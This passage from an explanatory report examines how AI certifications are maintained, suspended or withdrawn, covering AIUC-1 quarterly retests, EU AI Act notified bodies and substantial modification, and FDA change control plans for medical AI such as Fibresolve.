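AIUC also revises the standard each quarter. The planned dates are the first days of January, April, July and October, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. AIUC had also merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into the one on accountability.

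AIUC-1 could therefore be revised several times during the twelve months a certificate lasts. By comparison, holders of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates had three years to move to a single new edition. It is unclear whether a company certified under AIUC-1 in December has to meet January's new requirements at its next quarterly test or can wait for the annual reassessment. Fin advises buyers to check which version of the standard the auditors used, which suggests that certificates under different versions are in use at the same time.

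### When an agent fails or misses a retest

According to Fin, a certificate stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Tallis should therefore lose its certificate if it misses a test. Fin does not explain whether that would happen on the day the three months run out or only after a warning from AIUC.

It is less clear what happens to a certificate after a failed test. The testing requirements in AIUC's July release oblige a company to appoint testers, and the accompanying guidance calls for a record of the results, the repairs and how long the repairs took. The guidance does not set a pass mark or a fixed deadline for repairs, and it does not link a bad result to the certificate's status.

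Mindgard wrote in mid-2026 that AIUC had published no remediation procedure or grace period, and advised companies to ask their auditors about them. Mindgard sells software for testing AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about failing. AIUC may have published these details since then. Its July submission to the Financial Stability Board cites an AIUC page on re-certification.

More is known about what AIUC does before it issues a first certificate. Why You Should Join describes a customer service agent that testers trick into paying a refund against company policy. The company tightens the conditions for refunds, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until the agent passes. If AIUC handles quarterly failures in the same way, Tallis would keep its certificate while it repaired the booking tool, and the supermarket would not notice any change.

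That might be reasonable if the fault takes two days to repair, but less so if the repair takes two months and applicants keep losing their interviews. A certifier needs some rule for telling these cases apart, such as a maximum repair time for each level of severity. AIUC expects companies to set such limits themselves for the security weaknesses they find.

### Identifying the certified version

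The supermarket also needs to know which assistant AIUC tested. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides what to include. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is vague, the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use. He also recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because he thinks the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

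AIUC has recommended the kind of record that would help to the Financial Stability Board. It said banks' records of AI assessments should show the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any unresolved findings, and a status such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC also listed changes that should prompt a bank to reassess a system, including a new model version, new system prompts and new tools. Tallis's assistant would undergo at least one of these changes every week. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one when the bank can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

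The public information about an AIUC-1 certificate can be much less detailed. Since June 2026, companies have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI suppliers run by the Cloud Security Alliance (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The entry for Alpharun, which makes an AI sales coaching product, shows the version of the standard, "AIUC-1 v1.0", but not the version of the product, the date of the last retest or whether the certificate is active (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, 2025).

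The entry's date, 21 July 2025, is a poor guide to when AIUC issued the certificate. It is almost a year before the registry announced the trustmark, and two days before Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had emerged from stealth.

The Cloud Security Alliance did not explain in its announcement who removes a trustmark when a certificate lapses, or how soon. If nobody does, the supermarket could still find the trustmark in the registry after AIUC had withdrawn the certificate. AIUC may publish withdrawals elsewhere, but until a buyer has confirmed that, it is safer to ask AIUC about the certificate and the supplier for its latest test report.

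The number of AIUC-1 certificates is also unclear, and most of the evidence comes from holders' own announcements. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain one. Recraft (2025) announced in December that it was the first image generation company to do so, and KPMG has presented itself as the first of the four largest accounting firms with a certified AI capability. Mindgard, Zeltser and Fin do not mention any suspended or withdrawn certificate, but they were explaining the scheme rather than looking for failures, so AIUC may have withdrawn certificates that they do not mention.

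### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also works with companies to find and close gaps before it tests their agents, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor. Under the ISO rules for management systems, an auditor may not even suggest how to correct a nonconformity.

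No outside body accredits AIUC the way UKAS accredits British certification bodies, so no accreditation body could suspend AIUC if it let a failing agent keep its certificate. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC earns money when AI companies buy audits or insurance to win large customers. If it withdrew Tallis's certificate in April, it could lose next year's renewal fee and perhaps an insurance customer. Tallis also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

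AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The company has presented the certificate and the insurance as a pair from the start. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview by the law firm Orrick, chief executive Rune Kvist described them as the two things AIUC puts between agent companies and their customers. He told Fortune that insurance could align incentives where voluntary commitments by AI companies had not.

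The reply is somewhat persuasive for changes that an annual audit would miss. For example, an update to a customer service agent a month after the agent's release might lead it to pay out thousands of dollars in unauthorised refunds, a loss that a policy sold through AIUC could cover. If AIUC certified many agents whose makers handled updates this carelessly, claims would rise. Why You Should Join adds that the quarterly retests affect the price of the insurance, so accurate results are useful to AIUC.

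However, AIUC would not pay those claims itself. Mindgard explains that a partner insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC designs the insurance, sets the price and earns a commission. Part of that commission may depend on how low the losses are. Careless certification could therefore reduce AIUC's income and might eventually lead the insurer to end the partnership.

The insurance is also optional, and if Tallis has a certificate but no policy, AIUC loses no commission when the assistant goes wrong. Even with a policy, some harm never leads to a claim. For example, if the assistant wrongly told an applicant that a job was filled, the applicant would probably apply somewhere else and never learn of the mistake.

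UL similarly combines several roles: it chooses the requirements, assesses the product and issues the certificate. Its product terms again limit its liability to the customer's fees, and they don't require it to share the cost of later failures. Leaving aside damage to reputation, AIUC arguably has more to lose from a bad certificate than UL does. AIUC also disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could create false confidence.

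## The EU AI Act: when a notified body must suspend or withdraw

Certificates from UL and AIUC are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of some high-risk systems to get a certificate from a notified body before putting a system on the market. A notified body is a certification body that an EU member state has designated to do assessments required by EU law. If a certified system stops meeting the Act's requirements, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, the notified body is legally required to act.

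The requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so notified bodies have had little or no occasion to use the procedure.

### Which systems need a certificate

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk. Providers in seven of them, including hiring, assess themselves, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Tallis would therefore check its own quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on its hiring model.

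Tallis therefore has no certificate under the Act that anyone could suspend. If the March model is a substantial modification, Tallis must repeat the assessment, but Tallis is the first to judge whether it is one. The Commission may later require assessment by notified bodies in these seven areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

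The eighth area is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. They may choose any notified body unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution. For those systems, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, does the assessment.

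Few of the harmonised standards exist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by the time of the update, on quality management systems. A biometrics provider would need a notified body today because it could not use harmonised standards to show compliance with the other requirements. Once the remaining standards are available, it could apply them and do without a certificate.

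AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. If medical device law requires a notified body to assess a scanner, that body also checks the scanner's AI against the Act. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, objects that relying on product law produces a risk classification that does not adequately consider the risks specific to AI.

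### Audits, changes and Article 44

Marlow, another invented company, sells a face recognition system that football clubs use to pick out banned supporters at the gate. Its notified body follows Annex VII of the Act, which combines the two kinds of assessment that ISO keeps apart. The notified body approves Marlow's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the face recognition system. It can require more tests, or run its own if Marlow's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters.

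The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for a system in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. Marlow can ask for an extension of up to four more years, which requires a reassessment.

In the meantime, the notified body must periodically audit the quality management system, but Annex VII does not say how often. The auditors may test the face recognition system during an audit but do not have to. Audits also work badly against a company that sets out to deceive, as the French breast implant maker PIP did for years.

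Annex VII is stricter about changes than UL's terms. Marlow must tell the notified body before making any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, which it issues if it approves the change. UL's customers can release a new model the day after sending a notice, but Marlow has to wait for an answer, and Annex VII sets no deadline for it.

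Article 44(3) requires the notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless Marlow corrects the fault within "an appropriate deadline" set by the notified body. The wording suggests that the certificate stays fully valid until that deadline passes, so a notified body worried about wrongful stops at the gate would have to set a short one.

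The notified body must also take account of proportionality. Withdrawing a certificate over a missing page in the instructions would probably be disproportionate. If the system worked by day but not under floodlights, the notified body could restrict the certificate to daytime matches.

The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and Marlow must have access to an appeal procedure. Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal, how quickly, or whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal. It also sets no maximum length for a suspension, whereas the ISO rules for management systems suggest a maximum of six months.

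The notified body must then inform the authority that designated it, known as the notifying authority, of the restriction, suspension or withdrawal. *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule, shows that the notified body must also inform the other notified bodies. This makes it harder for Marlow to take a failed system to a less demanding notified body without mentioning the failure. Article 45 sets no time limit for these notices.

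The Act does not require anyone to tell the football clubs about a suspension. Marlow must enter the certificate's number and expiry date in the EU's public database of high-risk systems and keep its entry up to date, but the list of required details has no separate item for a suspension. A club that looked up the system might find a certificate with two years left and assume it was valid.

### Substantial modification

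Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change made after the system is on the market is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A change to the model's accuracy that the provider planned in that assessment is therefore not a substantial modification.

Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader than the definition. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the definition, a provider could test a new architecture, find that the system still complies and conclude that the change is not substantial. A notified body that followed the recital could require a new assessment before seeing the test results. The provider would have the better argument, because recitals guide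 interpretation but do not override the articles, but it would be taking a risk.

Article 43(4) separately exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment. A company like Marlow may or may not be able to use this exemption. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that adjusts itself while in use, but Marlow's engineers retrain the model in their office and send out a new version. They could rely instead on the definition of "substantial modification", which excludes any change that the provider planned. But if the definition already excludes every planned change, the exemption for learning systems seems to add nothing, so a strict reader could argue that Article 43(4) exempts planned changes only for systems that adapt themselves. That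 reading would require a provider to return to its notified body for routine retraining, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition's wording.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the rules to a hiring system much like Tallis's. CERRE is a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and some members supported or contributed to the series. In the example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it.

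CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the same system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

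The third of these requires no new code or training data, yet it could change who gets an interview more than a retraining would. In each case the answer depends heavily on what the vendor wrote down at the start. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor that describes many possible changes has more to prove at first but faces fewer reassessments later.

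The company that makes the change may also take on the provider's duties. If a football club substantially modified Marlow's system, the club would become the provider of the modified version and need its own conformity assessment. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, Marlow would have to give the club technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Marlow could be fined if it refused.

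### A face recognition system retrained every month

Suppose Marlow's notified body issues a four-year certificate in January. The technical documentation includes a plan for monthly retraining, in which Marlow will add recent images from the gates, keep the same model architecture and test the new model on 100,000 stored images. Marlow will release the new model only if that model wrongly flags no more than 1 in 1,000 people in any group by age, sex or skin tone, and misses no more than 5% of banned supporters. If a model fails, the clubs keep the previous one. At a ground with 40,000 spectators, the limit on wrongful flags allows about 40 wrongful stops per match.

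The April model wrongly flags 8 in 10,000 people in the worst-affected group, compared with 6 in 10,000 for the March model. This is within the limit, so Marlow releases the April model and files the test report. Marlow needs no new assessment if its plan qualifies under the Act. The notified body may first read about the April model at its next audit.

However, Annex VII requires providers to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, with no express exception for planned changes. Read literally, this could mean 48 notices over the life of the certificate. A notified body that had accepted the plan would probably not expect them, but Marlow would be wise to get that in writing.

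In May the retrained model catches more banned supporters but wrongly flags 14 in 10,000 women over 60. Under the plan, the clubs should keep the April model, but Marlow releases the May model anyway. This is likely a substantial modification, because the plan did not allow the change and the higher error rate probably affects compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement. Marlow should have told the notified body and waited for a decision before releasing the model.

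If the next audit is in November, the May model could be in use for six months before the notified body learns of it. The notified body might then give Marlow four weeks to fix the fault. Marlow might meet the deadline by reinstalling the April model, and would then keep its certificate. If it did nothing, the notified body would have to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate and send the notices that Article 45 requires.

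Marlow can also depart from its planned changes without making the system worse. A new architecture that halves the error rate is still an unplanned change, and Marlow must at least report it if it could affect compliance. If Marlow starts selling the system to shops to look for known shoplifters, the intended purpose changes and the system needs a new assessment, even though the model is the same.

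A plan can also be too loose. Suppose Marlow had promised only that each month's error rate would be at most 2% higher than the previous month's, so 100 errors could become 102. Every model could pass, and after 48 retrainings the error rate could be about 2.6 times the original. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the January model, would prevent this.

Following the plan does not always protect the certificate. The exemption spares Marlow a new assessment, but Article 44(3) applies whenever the system no longer meets the requirements. If crowds started wearing face masks and the system began to mistake one person for another, the notified body would have to act even if Marlow had changed nothing.

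CERRE describes a hospital where another company's planned change could cause this kind of failure. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first provider updates its system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives estimates unlike those in its validation data and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. If the second system no longer met the requirements, its notified body would have to act against a provider that might not know about the update.

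### Market surveillance authorities

A notified body can suspend Marlow's certificate, which should stop Marlow from selling the system to new clubs because the Act requires a valid assessment before sale. However, Article 44 does not require clubs that already have the system to switch it off. Marlow has a separate duty to correct, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think does not comply. If Marlow does nothing, a market surveillance authority must intervene.

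These authorities also oversee Tallis and other providers that assess their own systems. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the provider or another responsible company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal from the market stops further supply, while a recall returns the system to the provider or takes it out of use.

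The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and can be shorter under product law. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 44 sets no maximum for the deadline a notified body gives. An authority may also order action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, whereas a notified body can act only when a system fails to meet the requirements.

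People harmed by a system can reach the authority more easily than they can reach a certifier. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act may complain to the authority, so a rejected applicant need not know who, if anyone, certified Tallis. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority. Notified bodies cannot impose fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

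The authority's main disadvantage is that it has no regular contact with the provider. A notified body must audit Marlow periodically, but the Act does not guarantee that an authority will ever examine Tallis. An applicant who suspects that a model rejected them unfairly may not have enough evidence for a useful complaint. When an authority does find a fault in a certified system, it must inform the notified body, which can then review the certificate.

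The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the authority for some systems. These include most systems built by the same company or group that developed the general-purpose model they use, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and restrict, withdraw or recall the system. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

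For these systems, the Commission is also responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment before sale. It must delegate this work to notified bodies, and can end the delegation immediately if a notified body does the work badly. National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a system, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, a provider that updates its model monthly could change it four times. Unlike notified bodies, the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the names of the companies.

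### When a notified body loses its designation

Marlow could also lose its certificate because of a problem at the notified body. If the notifying authority has sufficient reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the Act's standards, it must investigate without delay and can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. The notified body then has 10 days to tell its clients, according to the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications*.

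The notifying authority must work out which certificates the notified body should never have issued and require it to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable time. The authority has three months to report its findings to the Commission and the other member states. The other certificates can remain valid under certain conditions.

| Event | Conditions for keeping the certificate | Duration |
|---|---|---|
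| The notified body closes by choice | Another notified body agrees in writing to take over | Up to 9 months, by the end of which the new body must complete a full assessment |
| Its designation is under suspension or restriction | The notifying authority confirms within one month that there is no risk and gives a timetable for repairs. Alternatively, the old body issues no new certificates, and it or a temporary replacement monitors the existing ones | No fixed limit |
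| It loses its designation | The provider's national authority confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body takes over immediately | 9 months, with possible extensions of 3 months each |

In the third case, the replacement notified body has 12 months to complete its assessment, but the certificate is initially valid for nine months. If Marlow's notified body lost its designation on 1 March, the certificate would run until 1 December, and the new assessment could take until the following March. Marlow would need a three-month extension to cover the gap. Extensions may not exceed "12 months in total", which could mean 12 months of extensions or 12 months of validity altogether.

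Marlow has to find another notified body to take over, and it may not be able to. The new body would become responsible for a system it has never examined, and it may already have a long queue. If every notified body declined, Marlow would lose its certificate even though it had done nothing wrong.

### The position in late 2026

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. It is unclear how many they have designated. The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay of the high-risk rules partly to slow progress in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, and partly to missing standards.

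The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as Marlow's and Tallis's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the article on certificates, which came into force on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. In theory, a notified body could already issue a certificate and be required to suspend it, but Marlow could keep selling its system without the certificate until the high-risk rules apply.

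The Omnibus left the definition of substantial modification unchanged, along with Articles 36, 44 and 45 and the exemption in Article 43(4). Its main change to Article 43 is that the assessment of AI in products must now include the provider's quality management system, and that the periodic audits in Annex VII apply. Machinery no longer falls under this procedure, because the Omnibus moved AI requirements for machines into the law on machinery.

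To increase the supply of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives that date as 27 July 2026, so the deadline is in late January 2028.

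The recitals describe those 18 months as the limit on the temporary power. On that reading, the power would end in February 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, and a body still waiting for designation would have to stop. But the article sets only a deadline for applying for designation, which suggests that such a body could continue. The difference could matter to makers of medical AI who want their certificates ready by August 2028.

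Providers also lack official guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. On 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published a draft since. Separate guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due under the Omnibus by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

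The one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, may help Marlow a little. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard covers quality management systems, which under the Act must include procedures for managing modifications. Marlow could use it to organise how it reviews and records each retraining, but would still need some other basis for deciding how much worse a model may become before the change is substantial.

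Companies with systems already on sale have more time. If Marlow sells its first system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without a certificate, as long as there is no significant change to the design. The Omnibus does not define "significant change", and the phrase differs from "substantial modification". Monthly retraining with the same architecture might not count, in which case Marlow could update its model for years without going to a notified body. A competitor that entered the market in January 2028 would need a certificate from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

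## Medical AI: approving model changes in advance

Nobody knows yet how well the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes will work, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with such changes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans for future changes to medical AI date from 2020, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

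### The older rule

Most makers of AI medical devices in the United States sell them under a clearance, which FDA grants when a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter for devices that need FDA's full premarket approval, generally the riskiest ones. With some exceptions, their makers must apply again for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

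Retraining can alter the result for any patient, so it can easily count as a significant change, and a new application takes months. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median review time of 162 days. Many of these were new products, and FDA might review a small update faster. Even so, if a company retrained its model every quarter and applied each time, it could have the next version ready before FDA had decided on the previous one.

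Applications were also expensive. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) argues that makers therefore rarely updated their products and hospitals kept using obsolete models. It cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Cost may not be the only reason, since many of the products had been on sale for just a few years and privacy law can prevent makers from keeping old training data.

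If the maker never changes the model, FDA's authorisation continues to describe the product correctly. The product can still become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, and the maker does not have to file a new application when that happens.

### The three parts of a change control plan

FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker may then release any change that follows the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan should contain. This FDA guidance is not binding, but FDA expects makers to follow any plan it has authorised.

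The plan starts with a list of modifications. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting another brand of scanner or improving results for one group of patients. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The maker should also say how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. If each hospital's copy adapts to its own patients, one authorisation could cover hundreds of different models.

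The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the latest one, to guard against the slow decline that Marlow's looser plan could have allowed. The protocol should also explain how the maker will tell users about updates and monitor the device afterwards. FDA suggests makers consider in advance when they would return to an earlier version.

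Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, supporting a new scanner and retraining for older patients might each be safe alone but cause too many false alarms together.

FDA does not intend to review these changes again, even if the maker later submits another application. However, a competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device must use the version FDA reviewed, not one the maker updated under the plan. FDA also recommends that the label describe the plan, the changes so far and the device's current performance. A hospital could therefore learn more about an update from the label than a supermarket can from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

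### Fibresolve: a worked example

Fibresolve analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring lung disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update to version 2 and was written partly by employees of the maker, IMVARIA.

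Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

Like version 1, version 2 had to have a sensitivity (the share of IPF patients it identifies) above 30% and a specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out) above 80%. The plan also required IMVARIA to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 did not.

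| Measure | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Change in sensitivity | No worse than −10 points | – | +3.6 points (95% interval: −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | No worse than −10 points | – | +1.4 points (95% interval: −0.5 to +3.7) |

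To meet the minimum for sensitivity, a version has to score well above 30%, because with only 83 IPF patients a model could score slightly above 30% by luck. In a standard significance test at the 5% level, it has to identify at least 33 of the patients, or about 40%, to show that its true sensitivity is above 30%. If a retrained version found only 32 (39%), IMVARIA would have to hold it back.

Version 2 passed, but it is not clearly better than version 1. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of cases, and the three extra patients could be due to chance. The plan required IMVARIA only to rule out a large decline.

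The result is also weak evidence of how well Fibresolve works on today's patients. The test cases come from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so a model that had trouble with newer scanners could still pass. A model can also meet an overall minimum while performing poorly in a subgroup. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of those with IPF.

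A maker could also keep training new candidates until one passes. If each poor model independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers state in advance how often a retraining method produces a model that fails the method's own pass mark. FDA does not explicitly ask for this figure, and the AI Act does not explicitly require it.

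### When a change fails its test or falls outside the plan

If a new version fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not release the version. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The authorisation stays in force and hospitals keep the previous version.

This works well as long as the previous version is still good. If the maker retrained the model because the old one was making more mistakes, hospitals are left with the faulty version while the maker tries again. The maker may then have to recall the old version.

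A significant change outside the plan usually needs a new application. FDA gives the hypothetical example of a patient monitor whose maker plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict a crisis before it begins, which the old one could not do. The maker must apply again before adding this use to the label, even though the new ability is an improvement.

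The maker must also follow the planned method. In another of FDA's examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. When the company does so, it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application.

If a maker releases such a change anyway, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the maker may not sell it. FDA can send a warning letter that lists the violations and asks the maker to correct them. It can also seek a seizure or an injunction.

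A recall deals with devices already in use. The maker usually starts a recall voluntarily, but FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A recall does not always remove the product, and for software it may consist of an update.

Withdrawing the authorisation is the closest equivalent to withdrawing a certificate, but this would be difficult for FDA with most AI devices. The law sets out a procedure for withdrawing a full premarket approval, but 159 of the 168 AI devices from 2024 have clearances instead. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against FDA for rescinding a knee implant's clearance without following the legal procedure for reclassifying devices.

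There appears to be no public case of a warning letter or withdrawal over a maker's failure to follow its change control plan. That may be because makers follow their plans, or because FDA rarely sees what they do. When the maker of a cleared device releases a planned change, it keeps the test results in its own records and does not have to send them to FDA. FDA might learn of a breach from an inspection, an injury report or the maker's next application.

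### How common plans and recalls are

FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. It is unclear how many of them have a change control plan. Almarie and colleagues read FDA's public summaries of the 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). FDA did not finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024, so they may be more common now. The study does not show how many of the 28 makers have used their plans.

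*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, by the end of that period. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports the same recall figure, but it uses the same dataset and so is not independent confirmation.

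Makers will probably end up recalling more than 4.8% of the devices, because many of the 903 were still new when the study ended. But the recall rate is a poor measure of how often models drift. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software, so hardware faults may explain many of the recalls.

The most common problem reported for recalled devices was that people had not used them as the maker expected (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). These categories do not show whether an update caused the fault or the model was faulty from the start.

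Better testing before authorisation might prevent some recalls. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study, 7.2% of devices for which this information was missing, and 2.6% of devices that had a study. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but this adjusted evidence is weak because the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52.

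### The EU's device rules

In the EU, notified bodies assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. A significant change to a device may require a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell AI devices whose models do not change.

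The wait for an audit can also be long. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year. A maker that had to wait more than a year for an audit had little reason to retrain its model every quarter.

Notified bodies audit device makers at least once every 12 months and, since the PIP breast implant scandal, also without warning. They must suspend, withdraw or restrict certificates on almost the same terms as in Article 44 of the AI Act.

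Notified bodies have been able to suspend or withdraw medical device certificates for years, so their decisions could show how the similar power in the AI Act might work. However, there seems to be no published count of the certificates they have suspended or withdrawn because an AI device changed.

The closest public evidence is field safety notices, in which makers tell users about a fault and how they will correct it. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 separate notices, concerning 39 of the 903 AI devices. A notice shows that the maker took action, but not whether the notified body acted on the certificate.

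In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including change control plans much like the American ones. The proposal would also replace the fixed five-year validity of certificates with periodic reviews. By late August 2026 it was still going through the European Parliament, where the public health committee had drafted amendments.

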